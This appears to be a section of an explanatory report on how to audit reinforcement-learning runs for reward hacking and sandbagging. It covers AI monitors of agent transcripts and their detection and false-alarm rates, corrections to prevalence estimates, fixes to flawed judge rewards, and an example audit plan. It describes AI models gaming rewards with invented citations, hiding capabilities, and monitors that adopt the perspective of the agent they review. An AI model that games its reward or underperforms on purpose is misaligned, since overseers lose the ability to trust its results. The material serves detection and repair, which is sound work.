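Studies of AI agents show the same problem. The evaluation group METR (2025) had people label transcripts of agent runs, then tested how well language models could find the misbehaviour. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the best models caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. METR concluded that such monitors are useful where people can review some false alarms, but need much improvement where very few are acceptable.

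In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the tests with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. At the same false-positive rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. OpenTools' news report on the study, *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, gives 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%. With 98% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, precision would be 40% if about 3% of cases involved misbehavior.

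These rates may not carry over to written answers. The strongest models in Quan and colleagues' benchmark were 11 to 16 points less accurate on two sets of agent transcripts than on the other data. The rates also may not carry over to real incidents. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent about $400,000 on AI analysis of some 1,300 transcripts when it investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. METR warned that one of its AI auditors often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing.

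Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are poorly suited to catching nearly every case but extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. The second part holds only if the false-positive rate is well known. An auditor can correct the share of responses flagged, $q$, for the detector's errors:

$$p = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

In the 2% example, the detector flags 7.32% of responses, and the formula correctly gives 2% when the auditor uses the true false-positive rate of 6%. If the auditor assumes 5%, the estimate rises to 3.5%, and if the auditor assumes 7%, it falls to 0.5%. An error of one percentage point in the false-positive rate can therefore make a rare exploit look nearly absent or almost twice as common as it is.

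### Matching the response to the cause

A format penalty does nothing against a format-invariant exploit. If an answer with an invented citation and an honest answer have the same layout, the penalty lowers both scores equally, so it doesn't change which one training favours.

Blocking individual phrases is not much better, so the repair has to change what the judge rewards. When Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject the winning pattern from an earlier run, exploitation began only 10 to 20 steps later, with a different pattern.

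| Confirmed cause | Change to the reward |
|---|---|
| The judge doesn't know the answer | Use trusted answers, or a judge that answers first and has passed a test on similar questions |
| The judge favours the user's view | Remove that view from the judge's copy of the question |
| The judge gives credit for unchecked citations | Give credit only if the source exists and a passage supports the claim |
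| The rubric rewards extra material, true or not | Add criteria that penalize false claims |

The detector should stay out of the reward for the same reason a second judge should. Penalizing every flagged response would also penalize honest ones flagged by mistake.

The next step is to discard the affected data, including any preference pairs or fine-tuning examples that came from the flawed judge. Lyu and colleagues cite evidence that a behaviour can return during reinforcement learning if about 1% of the fine-tuning data contains it. In the 2% example, discarding every flagged response leaves 56 exploits among 9,268 responses, or 0.6%, and also removes 6% of the honest responses. That may be acceptable. At 17% prevalence, 5.8% of the responses left by the same filter are exploits, so it would be safer to discard the whole batch or score it again with a repaired judge.

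If the policy has already trained on the flawed scores, developers should return to a checkpoint from before the exploit began. They should choose one well before the estimated start, because the best detector in CHERRL placed the start of one exploit 82 steps too late.

### An audit with 1,000 checks

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 responses from a training run and can pay raters to check 1,000 of them. If each response contains four claims, checking them would take about 160 hours at the pace of Jain and colleagues' unaided raters.

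The auditor first uses automated tests to estimate exposure on hard questions and selects three exploit types, one of which is not used to tune the detector. The checks are then divided as follows.

| Responses to check | Checks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Honest partners of 150 planted exploits | 150 | Confirm that they are honest before testing the detector |
| Planted exploits hidden among the raters' other work | 50 | Measure how many exploits the raters recognize |
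| Random flagged responses | 200 | Measure precision |
| Random unflagged responses | 300 | Look for missed exploits |
| Fresh responses after the repair | 300 | Find out whether the repair worked |

Suppose the detector flags 732 responses. Raters find 39 exploits among the 200 flagged responses they check and 2 among the 300 unflagged ones. Weighted by the size of each group, that gives

$$732 \times \frac{39}{200} + 9{,}268 \times \frac{2}{300} \approx 143 + 62 = 205$$

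exploits, or about 2% of all responses. If the raters recognized 40 of the 50 hidden exploits, dividing by 0.8 raises the estimate to about 2.6%.

Precision is fairly clear at about 20%, but recall is uncertain because the raters found only 2 exploits among the 300 unflagged responses they checked. The detector could plausibly have missed anywhere from about 17 to 222 exploits, so recall could be anywhere from 39% to 89%, even before allowing for the raters' mistakes. The planted test gives a more precise figure for recall, but only for the types of exploit it includes.

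The auditor next sorts the 41 confirmed exploits by cause. If 30 involve invented citations, developers should make the reward depend on a check that cited sources exist, discard the affected data, and retrain from an earlier checkpoint.

The auditor uses the last 300 checks on responses from the retrained policy, on prompts that nobody used for the repair. If prevalence were still 2.6%, raters who recognize 80% of exploits would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding none. Finding none would therefore be good evidence that the repair had worked, and would put an upper limit of about 1.25% on prevalence. If raters find more invented citations, the new source check needs work. If they find a different exploit, the auditor should measure its exposure and plant examples of it before the next run.
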